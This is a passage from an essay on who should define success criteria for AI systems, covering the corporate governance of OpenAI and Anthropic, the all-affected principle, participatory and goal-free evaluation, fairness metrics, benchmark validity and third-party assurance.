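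Section 367 limits who can sue over how directors balance these interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent. For an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2 per cent is $10 billion. Once such a company lists its shares, 400 people with $5,000 each could meet the threshold. An affected group could therefore, in principle, buy enough shares to sue, but it would usually need to have owned them when the directors made the decision. It would also still face the test in section 365(b), which is lenient towards directors.

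Section 366 requires the company to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore decides what counts as success and how to measure it, and then assesses its own company. A company's certificate or bylaws can require it to publish the statement or use an outside standard, but Delaware law doesn't require either.

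A supporter could say that this still protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful project, because shareholders will find it hard to punish them in court. That is an advantage over an ordinary company, but it helps affected people only if the directors want to protect them.

### OpenAI

The leading AI companies have adopted the language of the stakeholder view. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, observes that they all say they will "benefit humanity". This is hard to fail as a success criterion because it has no metric or threshold. It also gives no particular person a claim. If a translator loses work to a chatbot, the company can still argue that humanity as a whole benefited, since humanity also includes the chatbot's users.

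OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Under the structure it announced in October 2025, the non-profit is called the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. At the restructuring the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

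A charity can formally overrule investors about what the company is for, but the charity and the company have mostly the same directors. OpenAI says that this avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success together. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, calls it a conflict of interest, because the same directors must put the charity's mission first on one board while investors press them for returns on the other. By its count, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

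Christiano's appointment also shows how outsiders can influence OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that gave the Foundation a year to add a director who served only the non-profit. The Foundation did so about six weeks before the deadline. Campaigners, including Bracy, had urged California to intervene. They had no vote at OpenAI and relied on a public official with legal power over it, much as Mitchell, Agle and Wood would predict. The critics complain that one extra director was the bare minimum, and they have a point, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards.

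An earlier episode suggests that even a board with full formal control can lose a fight over the company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute what happened, and the dismissal may not have served the public. But employees and investors could threaten to take their labour and money elsewhere, and the "humanity" the directors were supposed to serve had no such leverage.

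### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation that first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to the certificate that Lévesque quotes, its specific public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is meant to hold the company to this purpose. When Anthropic (2026) announced that the economist Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, it described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company.

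The trust's main power is over the board. Shortly before the share sale, a blogger writing as loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust elected four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public. Loops presumes that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but outsiders can't check whether it does or how large a majority it requires.

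The share sale left the trust with the right to appoint most of Anthropic's directors. It also gave the company's seven founders, through a single special share, 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). An investor who buys shares on the stock exchange therefore can't outvote them. This is far from Friedman's picture of an executive who answers to the owners, though the founders are owners too.

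One group of stakeholders, Anthropic's employees, does get a formal say. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a check on the trust's power over one of its four directors. If the trust nominates this director, or tries to remove them without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Employees can't start the process, and they vote only on a person, not on the company's aims. Still, this is more say than either company gives customers or people affected by its products.

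### Who could change the aims

To change the purpose in a Delaware company's certificate, the board normally has to propose the change and shareholders then vote on it. At Anthropic, directors chosen mostly by the trust would probably have to agree with the founders. At OpenAI, the Foundation has the most influence because it can replace the company's directors, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware would probably want to be involved because they spent nearly a year negotiating the present structure.

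However, most decisions that affect people don't require a change of purpose. "Benefit humanity" is compatible with many views about how often a model may give wrong medical advice, or whether a customer may use it to rank job applicants. At both companies, the board and the managers it oversees can settle such questions without amending the certificate.

A trustee or a Foundation director may care a great deal about the applicants, and independence from investors should make it easier to act on that concern. But the applicants didn't choose these people and can't remove them. If an employer's tool runs on Claude or one of OpenAI's models and wrongly ranks an applicant 400th, the applicant has no vote in either company and, without enough shares, can't sue its directors for failing to balance the interests of those it affects.

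## The view that affected people should share the decision

Some people would give applicants, and affected people generally, a share in setting the success criterion rather than leave it to a well-meaning trustee. The democratic argument for this is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that significantly affect them. The knowledge argument is that affected people notice harms and uses that a funder's metric omits, so a criterion written without them will be worse. Only the democratic argument would still apply if a funder knew everything the applicants know.

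### People outside the deal

In *The Public and Its Problems*, the philosopher John Dewey (1927) distinguishes a transaction's effects on the people who take part in it from its effects on everyone else. A conversation between two merchants is normally private, but it becomes a public matter if they use it to plan a monopoly, because other people will pay higher prices. Dewey defines the public as everyone whom such indirect consequences affect so seriously that the consequences need to be managed systematically. When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the bank and the vendor are parties to the deal, while the applicants the model rejects belong to the public.

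In Dewey's account, officials represent the members of a public because those members aren't parties to the transaction. He doesn't conclude that each member should help to decide. But he thinks new technology creates new publics faster than political institutions can adapt, so a public may stay unorganised for a long time. The 800 people whom the benefits department's tool wrongly flags are a public of this kind.

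The all-affected principle goes further than Dewey by giving affected people themselves a say. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, traces it to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, quotes Archon Fung's view that the principle should also cover administrative agencies, private corporations and civic organisations.

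In *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, Saunders-Hastings and Reich argue that people affected by a charitable foundation's decisions should have a share in making them. They consider the objection that a foundation may spend as it likes within rules set by democratic governments. They respond that this might be acceptable if everyone affected had a fair say in those rules, but people in poor countries have little influence over the international system that constrains them.

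They also argue that excluding people while claiming to act for their benefit is especially disrespectful. They compare this to wealthy parents who set up a trust fund for their adult children but restrict how the children may use the money. The children are better off and can turn the money down, but the arrangement still implies that they can't run their own lives. On this view, the donor who pays for a flood-warning model may choose whether to help and which farmers to help, but should share control over what counts as a useful warning.

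### What the metric leaves out

Dewey's best-known illustration of the knowledge argument is that the wearer of a shoe knows best whether and where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. By the same reasoning, a benefits applicant does not need training in statistics to know that a three-week freeze on payments does more harm than a request for another document.

Speech devices for disabled people offer an example from AI. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) report that much of the research on these devices has aimed to make speech more efficient, but users also want to time a joke, show that they are listening and sound like themselves. Some have used a poorly fitting voice for so long that it feels like their own, and a better match can feel wrong. Counting words per minute would not measure any of this. Teleki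 and colleagues propose asking users what they meant to convey, asking their conversation partners what came across, and judging the gap by criteria the user defines. The proposal doesn't yet show that devices designed this way work better.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich describe a case with higher stakes, an HIV/AIDS programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. By 2005 deaths from AIDS had fallen significantly, so the programme had worked by a criterion that covered only AIDS. But child mortality and pregnancy-related deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from primary care. The director of a partner organisation, the Global Fund, acknowledged a possible "distorting effect" but said that funding local health wasn't its job.

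The timing doesn't prove that the programme caused the other deaths. Saunders-Hastings and Reich also think the foundation's work probably does far more good than harm. It is unclear whether a panel of patients would have spotted the cause. A pregnant woman at a clinic without a doctor would know that something was wrong, but finding out why might require a health ministry's figures.

The knowledge argument also gives only limited support for sharing power, because a funder could learn from a good survey what problems people have and still make the decision alone. Dewey answers that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, so the public must be able to make them pay attention. That is plausible, but it depends on how experts behave. Someone who wants to defend a right to take part even when experts behave well needs the democratic argument.

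### The boundary problem

A group can't vote on who belongs to it until it has decided who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, doesn't solve the problem, because who is affected depends on what is decided.

The two settings of the benefits tool show why. The loose setting wrongly flags 800 people and the strict one 250. Suppose the loose setting also flags everyone the strict one flags. Then there are 550 people who are wrongly flagged only if the department picks the loose setting. If only people who are actually affected can vote, whether these 550 can vote depends on the result of the vote.

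Goodin concluded that a coherent version of this view must include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. For the tool, this means at least all 10,000 applicants. But the department could also abolish the checks, cut benefits or give the money to hospitals, and each option brings in more people. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) summarise Goodin's answer as the view that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them.

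*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but points out that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Dahl had already worried about this, quoting a friend who suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should take part in American elections because the results matter so much to them. A company whose chatbot people use in almost every country would have a similar problem.

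The problem is more manageable for a single AI project than for a state, because the department can list its options. If the options are the loose setting, the strict setting and manual checks, the possibly affected are the people who would fare differently under at least one of them. But whoever writes the list helps determine who may vote. If "no checks at all" isn't on the list, people who would have gained from that option may not get a vote.

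### Subjection and stakes

The all-subjected principle narrows the group that shares a decision by giving a say only to people whom the decision binds. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) distinguishes two versions of it. In one, people are subjected to a decision if someone threatens them with sanctions for disobeying it. In the other, it is enough that someone claims the authority to give them orders. The benefits applicants, including foreign residents who can't vote, qualify under both versions because they must submit to the checks or lose their money. A landlord whose rent arrives late because the department has frozen a tenant's payments is affected but doesn't qualify, because nobody has given the landlord an order.

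This principle suits governments better than companies. An employer that ranks a job applicant 400th hasn't ordered the applicant to do anything, so under this principle the applicant gets no say, however much the ranking matters. Many of the AI systems that worry people also affect them without giving them orders.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, would include everyone with something at stake and give them power in proportion to their stakes. A stake is how much the decision affects a person's interests, and strong feelings don't increase it. This makes Goodin's problem less serious, since wrongly leaving out someone who is barely affected would make little difference to the result.

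Suppose a million taxpayers fund the department, each error found saves them 2,000 euros in total, and a wrongful flag harms an applicant by the equivalent of 1,000 euros through delayed payments and distress. The strict setting misses 50 more errors than the loose one, which costs the taxpayers 100,000 euros, or 10 cents each. It also spares 550 people a wrongful flag, which is worth 550,000 euros. Nobody knows in advance who those 550 are, so the benefit is a reduced risk for all 9,700 applicants without serious errors, worth about 57 euros each.

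The three principles would treat the people involved as follows.

| | All-affected | All-subjected | Proportional: total weight in choosing a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,700 applicants without serious errors | Included | Included | 550,000 |
| 1 million taxpayers | Included | Excluded, since the checks don't bind them | 100,000 |
| Caseworkers | Included | Included, since they must follow the department's instructions | Small |
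| Landlords of flagged applicants | Included | Excluded | Small, unless rent arrives very late |

If everyone has one vote and votes in their own interest, the taxpayers outnumber the applicants by about 100 to 1 and the loose setting wins. If votes are proportional to stakes, the applicants win by 550,000 to 100,000 and the department adopts the strict setting. Under the all-subjected principle, the taxpayers have no vote on the setting, although they pay for the mistakes.

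Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that can make a gain count for more when the person is worse off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, the person's vote has the weight

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

If people vote for their own interests, *x* wins when its supporters' total gains, measured this way, exceed its opponents' total losses. In other words, *x* wins when the sum of *f*(*I*) over everyone is higher under *x*. Weighted voting therefore picks the option with the highest total, and it can't produce a cycle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*, as ordinary majority voting can. The weights must be worked out separately for each pair of options, because the caseworkers, for example, may hardly care which setting the tool uses but care a great deal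 about whether it replaces them.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people need to vote even if their stakes are already known, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they prefer. This is fair, but whoever estimates the stakes still has a great deal of power. In the example, the strict setting wins only if a wrongful flag costs an applicant more than about 182 euros, one-eleventh of the value of finding an error. The same threshold applies to the manager who subtracts *w* points for each wrongful flag, so the dispute over *w* becomes a dispute over stakes.

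Measuring stakes also requires a view about justice. Only the loose setting would find the errors of 50 applicants, who might otherwise each keep 2,000 euros by mistake, and someone has to decide whether their interest in keeping the money deserves any weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that stakes depend on a theory of justice, and they offer proportionality as a guideline, not an exact formula.

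They also mention that a vote on a small committee can have no effect. If one member has one vote and three others have two each, any two of those three can form a majority, and the single vote never changes the result. A department that gives applicants the single vote on such a board gives them no voting power.

### Voting on the rule or on the case

Valentini doubts that any of these principles works in general. Hiring decisions greatly affect job candidates, but it would be absurd to let the candidates vote on them. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly argued that rejected suitors may be deeply affected by a decision about marriage but have no right to a say in it. In Valentini's view, who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on what is feasible. Effects on other people mostly matter for how the decision-makers should reason, and even then only within limits set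 by the activity's purpose. A university hiring a lecturer should treat candidates fairly, but it shouldn't choose based on who most needs the work.

Supporters can answer that letting candidates pick the winner is different from letting them help decide what counts as a fair ranking tool. As Saunders-Hastings and Reich observe, theorists usually apply the all-affected principle to laws and institutions, not to every decision made under them. A success criterion is closer to a law, because it applies to thousands of people and is set before anyone knows who will win or lose.

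This reply seems right, but Valentini's point about purpose still matters. If candidates for the rail operator's controller posts set the criterion by themselves, they might make the job too easy to get, and passengers would bear the risk.

### Evaluation as negotiation

People who evaluate schools, clinics and welfare programmes argued about whether affected people should share the decision decades before the question became urgent for AI. In *Fourth Generation Evaluation* (1989), Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln described three earlier generations of evaluators. The first measured programmes, the second described them and the third judged them. Guba and Lincoln complained that evaluation had served the managers who commissioned it, and wanted evaluators to run a negotiation instead. For the benefits tool, the negotiation would go roughly as follows.

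1. The evaluator agrees terms with the department and identifies the people who run the tool, those who benefit from it and those whom it harms.
2. Each group states its claims (what is good about the tool), its concerns (what is bad about it) and its issues (points on which reasonable people disagree). The department might claim that the tool saves time, and applicants might raise the concern that it freezes their payments.
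3. The evaluator takes each group's points to the others, who respond and may change their minds.
4. The evaluator sets aside whatever the groups now agree on and gathers evidence on the rest, such as how long a freeze lasts.
5. Representatives meet to negotiate what remains, with the evaluator as mediator.

Ernest House and Kenneth Howe developed deliberative democratic evaluation in a 1999 book, *Values in Evaluation and Social Research*. They ask the evaluator to include all relevant interests, set up a dialogue in which people can work out what they really want, and make sure the groups weigh reasons and evidence instead of just bargaining. The evaluator must also watch for imbalances of power and find someone to represent those who can't attend. One of their examples is the Swedish evaluator Ove Karlsson, who consulted politicians, managers, staff, parents and children about after-school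 centres.

The two approaches differ over who draws the conclusion. Suppose the applicants say the tool flags more people than the caseworkers did, but the department's records show that it flags fewer, 1,000 against 1,200. Guba and Lincoln's evaluator would show everyone the figures and let the groups revise their views. House and Howe's evaluator would also do this, but would reject the claim in the final report if the applicants stuck to it. House and Howe's approach seems better, since a group that is wrong about the facts can hurt itself as well as others.

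In practice, both approaches depend on the client. A department that doesn't want applicants at the table can hire a different evaluator.

### Spokespeople and organised groups

Even a department willing to share the decision has to find people who can speak for the applicants. Those who volunteer may be more confident or angrier than most applicants, or more likely to be free on weekday afternoons. If the department chooses the representatives itself, as project leads usually did in the projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, it may choose people who agree with it.

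Self-selection isn't always a flaw. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that if people with little at stake stay at home, an ordinary vote can produce much the same result as one weighted by stake. If 40 per cent of the electorate cares strongly and all of them vote, they win once more than a third of the other 60 per cent abstain. But this assumes that the people with the most at stake can turn up, and an applicant whose payments have stopped may have no money for the bus. Paying people to attend would help, as would inviting applicants at random and checking the spokespeople's views against a survey.

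A related worry is that a well-organised association could take over a panel, and its officers' priorities might differ from those of most applicants. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the extra leverage that comes from organisation as an illegitimate source of power, but admit that it is hard to remove without restricting freedom of association. Excluding affected people wouldn't solve this problem, because vendors and other organised interests can also lobby officials in private. A panel at least lets the weaker side answer them.

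### Expertise and delay

Many critics doubt that lay people understand AI well enough to judge it. Dewey thought that the public didn't need to conduct expert investigations itself, as long as it could judge what the findings meant for its own concerns. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give experts no extra votes, since technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. They still expect experts to have more influence, because experts can persuade others. Both replies depend on experts explaining themselves clearly. Experiments would be needed to find out whether lay people can then write a criterion that engineers can use.

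Delay is a more serious objection, because affected people may suffer from it. Valentini notes that giving more people a say in hiring can worsen conflicts and lead to stalemate. If the benefits department receives its 10,000 applications every month, the caseworkers wrongly flag 1,000 people a month, while the tool would wrongly flag 800 on its loose setting. Discussing the tool for six months would mean 1,200 extra wrongful flags. The department could avoid much of this by holding the discussion while the vendor builds the tool, or by starting with the strict setting and reviewing it later. It could also agree on a deadline and on what happens if the panel can't decide.

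### Participation for show

The most damaging charge, that participation can be an empty gesture, comes from people who favour it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. She put consultation in the middle and called it tokenism, because officials could listen to residents and then do as they had planned. Saunders-Hastings and Reich make a similar complaint about foundations, which they say "pay lip service" to empowering the people they help.

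Mona Sloane and colleagues applied the criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), where they warned against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images to prove to a website that they aren't robots take part in building AI only as workers, usually without pay. A company that described this as community involvement would improve its reputation without giving those people any say.

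Consultation can also leave people worse off. If applicants spend two evenings discussing a threshold the department has already chosen, they lose that time, and the department can later answer their complaints by saying they were involved.

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues share the worry that powerful organisations will co-opt participation, but still support it. They want organisers to be clear about what participation is for and who should benefit. One of their cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech recognition for the Māori language. Māori speakers contributed hundreds of hours of recordings, and Te Hiku kept control of the data instead of handing it to an outside technology company. The speakers were unpaid here too, but an organisation from their own community decided what their work was for.

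The benefits department doesn't belong to its applicants, so it can't copy this arrangement. But it could publish the panel's recommendations beside its own decision, explain every difference, and say before the first meeting which choices are still open. If the department has signed the contract and fixed the threshold by then, applicants would have good reason not to attend.

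## The view that good reasons and independent judges matter more than who decides

Giving applicants a share in the decision doesn't guarantee a good one. A panel could vote for a threshold that delays everybody's payments, even though an unelected official had proposed a better one. Some people would therefore judge a success criterion by the reasons for it, whether they come from a funder, an applicant or a consultant. They usually add that someone independent should check both the reasons and the results.

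### Why reporting every metric isn't enough

Some developers publish "model cards", which list a model's accuracy for different groups of people alongside several measures of fairness. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting every metric does not avoid arguments about metrics, because somebody must still decide whether the figures are acceptable, and to do that they need to know which figures matter most.

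The main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans. The bank could compare how often each group gets a loan (demographic parity). It could also compare each group's false positive rate, which is the share of people unable to repay a loan who get one anyway. Mathematicians have proved that a system can almost never do best on all the common fairness measures at once.

Equal approval rates can conflict with equal false positive rates. Suppose two groups have 100 loan applicants each, 80 people in group A and 50 in group B would repay, and the bank can predict perfectly who they are. If it lends only to those people, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, but the approval rates are 80% and 50%. To raise group B's approval rate to 80%, the bank must lend to 30 people who will default. Group B's false positive rate then rises to 60% (30 of the 50 who can't repay), while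 group A's stays at zero. A model card could list all these figures, but they wouldn't determine which policy is fairer.

Equalising approval rates can mean lending to more people in a disadvantaged group, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than no loan at all. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations from 2018 in which equalising approval rates often harmed the disadvantaged group. Banks predict repayment imperfectly, so some of the extra borrowers would repay. If a default harms a borrower three times as much as a repaid loan helps, the extra lending benefits the group only if more than three-quarters of the extra borrowers repay. This is a good argument for caring about reasons as well as votes, since rejected applicants could vote for equal approval rates in good faith and end up poorer.

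### From a concept to a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose choosing a metric in two steps. The first narrows a broad concept, such as fairness, to a "conception", or specific interpretation. (Wallach and colleagues' framework has a similar step, from the background concept to the systematised concept.) To choose between conceptions, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp ask what the concept is good for in the setting at hand. They suggest that fairness is valuable mainly because it guides how people treat each other and so promotes harmony and trust. The second step breaks the conception into measurable components, with reasons for including each one and for its weight.

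The analysis of the loan algorithm starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged most and that everyone must have a fair chance at desirable positions. On this view, the bank should look at the finances of the worst-off group. The simulations suggest that loans people can't repay do the most financial damage, so the bank should compare false positive rates.

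That last inference is a little loose, because two groups can have equally high false positive rates. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recognise that Rawls cares about how well off the worst-off group is, not about equal rates. They expect equal rates to coincide with better outcomes for that group in this case, and if they don't, the bank can measure the group's finances directly.

Rawls's account leads to different metrics in other settings. In medical diagnosis, a missed disease may do the most damage, so false negatives would matter more. In hiring, equal opportunity comes first, so the metric should measure whether an applicant's social background affects their chances. For the benefits tool, the same reasoning would probably favour limiting wrongful flags, because a frozen payment hurts the poorest applicants most. But it doesn't set a threshold, so the department and the applicants could accept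 the whole argument and still disagree about whether four wrongful flags per error found is too many.

They could also start from different conceptions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp discuss work on insurance that distinguishes two kinds of solidarity. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of young and older drivers, who cost it an average of 900 and 300 euros a year each. Under "risk solidarity" everyone shares all the risks and pays 600. Under "chance solidarity" people share costs only with those who face similar risks, so young drivers pay 900 and older drivers 300. Both approaches treat like cases alike, but they differ on which cases are alike.

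Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult in practice, and that the loan argument assumes Rawls's account. They recommend that assessors state which conception they adopted and why. This would expose careless choices, such as a metric that nobody can connect to fairness, but it will often leave several defensible criteria, and someone will still have to choose among them.

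### Ignoring the funder's aims

In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven suggested "goal-free evaluation", in which evaluators avoid learning what a programme is meant to achieve and find out what it actually does. Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, traces the idea to the product tests in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Its testers draw up their own standards and check whether the product meets them, without asking manufacturers about their aims.

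Youker, a former student of Scriven's who promotes the method, sets out four principles. An evaluator of the benefits tool could apply them like this:

1. Choose which effects to examine without consulting the department's aims.
2. Find out what happened, for example by following several hundred applicants for six months.
3. Work out whether the tool caused it, perhaps by comparing offices that use the tool with offices that don't.
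4. Judge how far each effect is good, bad or neutral.

An evaluator who knows that the department bought the tool to raise its hit rate may measure only the hit rate. One who doesn't know this might notice that flagged applicants fall behind on their rent, or that fewer people apply for benefits at all.

The method may suit general-purpose AI products particularly well because they have no single aim. An evaluator could watch what students, patients and office workers do with a chatbot, and record lost skills or bad medical advice as readily as hours saved. Youker describes a comparable case from Kalamazoo, Michigan, where anonymous donors paid for local public-school graduates to go to college but refused to state their goals, so evaluators have to judge the gift without knowing what it was meant to achieve.

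Goal-free evaluation has practical limits. Nobody can look for every effect of a product that millions of people use. Effects also have to occur before anyone can find them, so evaluators can't use it to approve a system in advance without a trial. Hiding the aims from evaluators is hard when the software is called a fraud detector, although Youker points out that evaluators can know the aims and disregard them, as product testers do.

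The fourth principle raises a deeper difficulty. Suppose the evaluator finds that 500 fewer people apply for benefits each month. The department may be pleased if it thinks they were cheats. Even if all 500 were entitled to the money, someone would have to weigh their loss against the errors the tool caught. Scriven proposed comparing effects with the needs of the people affected, but then the evaluator has to decide what those people need. The political scientist Evert Vedung removed needs from the method to save time, and Youker agrees with him. Leaving needs out makes evaluations quicker but gives the evaluator less to justify the verdict with.

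Product testing makes it easy to overlook the question of whose interests should count, because testers can take the buyer's side. That works for a toaster, which the buyer usually also uses. But the buyer of a credit-scoring model is the bank, and the scores also affect the people applying for loans.

Youker reports that most evaluators regard goal-free evaluation as rhetoric, or as a reminder to set better goals. But it seems to have a practical use as a second opinion. The department could have one team test the tool against the success criterion and another look for the tool's effects without knowing the criterion.

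### How often benchmarks come with good reasons

If a criterion needs a justification, people who build tests for AI should provide one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often they do. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing or substantially changing a benchmark for language models.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
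|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of all papers |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of papers that give one |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of all papers |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% of all papers |

The first two rows together mean that only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. A contested definition isn't always the researchers' fault, because people will disagree about "harmlessness" however carefully researchers define it. Bean and colleagues mainly want researchers to state which meaning they chose. The 46.6% of papers that offered no evidence of validity are harder to excuse, since the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as a researcher's suggestion that the design better captured what users wanted.

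The choice of questions can also undermine a benchmark. About 39% of the papers relied at least partly on readily available data. Bean and colleagues cite questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will perform with large ones.

These percentages are approximate, because most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and it stops at 2024.

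*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should usually rank models similarly, but agreement between safety benchmarks was often weak. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore meet a criterion of "low bias" partly because its model is good at reasoning.

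Weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because two tests may use different but equally reasonable definitions of bias. A buyer would still need to know which definition a score is based on.

Branford and Kraft doubt that better definitions would be enough. They argue that benchmarks owe much of their authority to the prestige and commercial advantage that high scores bring, so technical fixes don't solve the main problem. They are probably right that a sharper definition of bias wouldn't stop a company from publishing only its most flattering score. But to support their complaint that benchmarks mislead people, they also need the kind of evidence Bean and colleagues ask for, showing that the tests don't measure what their makers claim.

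### Bringing in an outside assessor

Someone outside the project could ask for these reasons and check them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) have designed a procedure for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They distinguish assurance from an audit, which mainly checks a system's results after deployment. Assurance also covers how people made the decisions behind the system, and it can start before anyone builds it.

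The framework consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a scoring guide and a template for the final report. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the affected communities, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then scores each part of the project on a four-point scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", gives the system an overall grade and recommends improvements.

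Several questions concern the choices behind a success criterion. Developers have to describe how they selected their metrics. The optional questions for designers include what defines success and why they measure it that way. Leaders and deployers, the people who put the system into use, explain which stakeholders they talked to and what they did with those stakeholders' opinions. Deployers may also have to explain how they chose the stakeholders. The questions for affected people cover how the system might affect them and how they can give input, but not what it should achieve.

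The scoring gives organisations a reason to consult stakeholders. A team that engages no relevant stakeholders at some stage of the project scores "Lagging" for that item, and one "Lagging" score is enough to keep the overall grade in the bottom two of four grades. The team can reach the next level, "Basic", by engaging some stakeholders and using some of their feedback, without giving anyone a formal say in the decision.

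Unlike Scriven's evaluator, the assessor pays close attention to the owner's aims. The report template has the assessor give an opinion on whether the results comply with "the intended goals of the system". One expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed liked this, because organisations are more motivated to improve when the goals are their own. The assessor also considers whether the benefits outweigh the harms, including harms outside the organisation, so a tool could meet its owner's goals and still get a poor grade.

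Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. One attributed the project to the business's "aggressiveness" in showing that it was doing something with AI. Another said the team was "building something that no one was asking for", since it hadn't properly consulted the employees meant to use the tool. The company never deployed it. The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One staff member wanted to know how the tool affected people later on, but had no way to find out.

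So the interviews can reveal real problems. But the first project had already ended, and Kim and colleagues had used those interviews to help write the scoring guide, so it was hardly an independent test. They collected no data or code from either project, so they could not try the checks on results. They also interviewed none of the people in need of housing, and the same member of staff doubted that those people would understand the questions. Most of the six outside experts they interviewed thought the framework was sound overall, but the experts judged it mainly from a short presentation. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that only long-term studies could show whether assurance improves AI systems.

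### Who pays the judge?

Independent assessors also depend on clients for their income. If the department hires the assessor, it can choose a more lenient one next year, or none at all. A lawyer at a car manufacturer told Kim and colleagues that they could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. If few organisations are willing to be assessed, assessors have even more reason to please those that are.

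The same concern applies to people who design the tests. OpenAI, for example, paid for the creation of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, then advertised its own model's results on it. Kim and colleagues' work received funding from the US standards agency NIST and from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. PwC could benefit if assurance became standard practice, though this doesn't show that it influenced the framework.

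Supporters of independent evaluation reply mainly by proposing rotation, pooled funding and disclosure. Suppose the assessor charges the department 50,000 euros a year and hopes to keep the work for ten years. After the first report, another 450,000 euros depends on keeping the department's favour. If the department must change assessors every three years, only 100,000 euros depends on it. With pooled funding, every organisation that uses such tools pays into a common fund, and a separate body assigns the assessors. The department then can't reward a favourable verdict, so the amount at stake falls to zero, as long as those organisations don't control the body.

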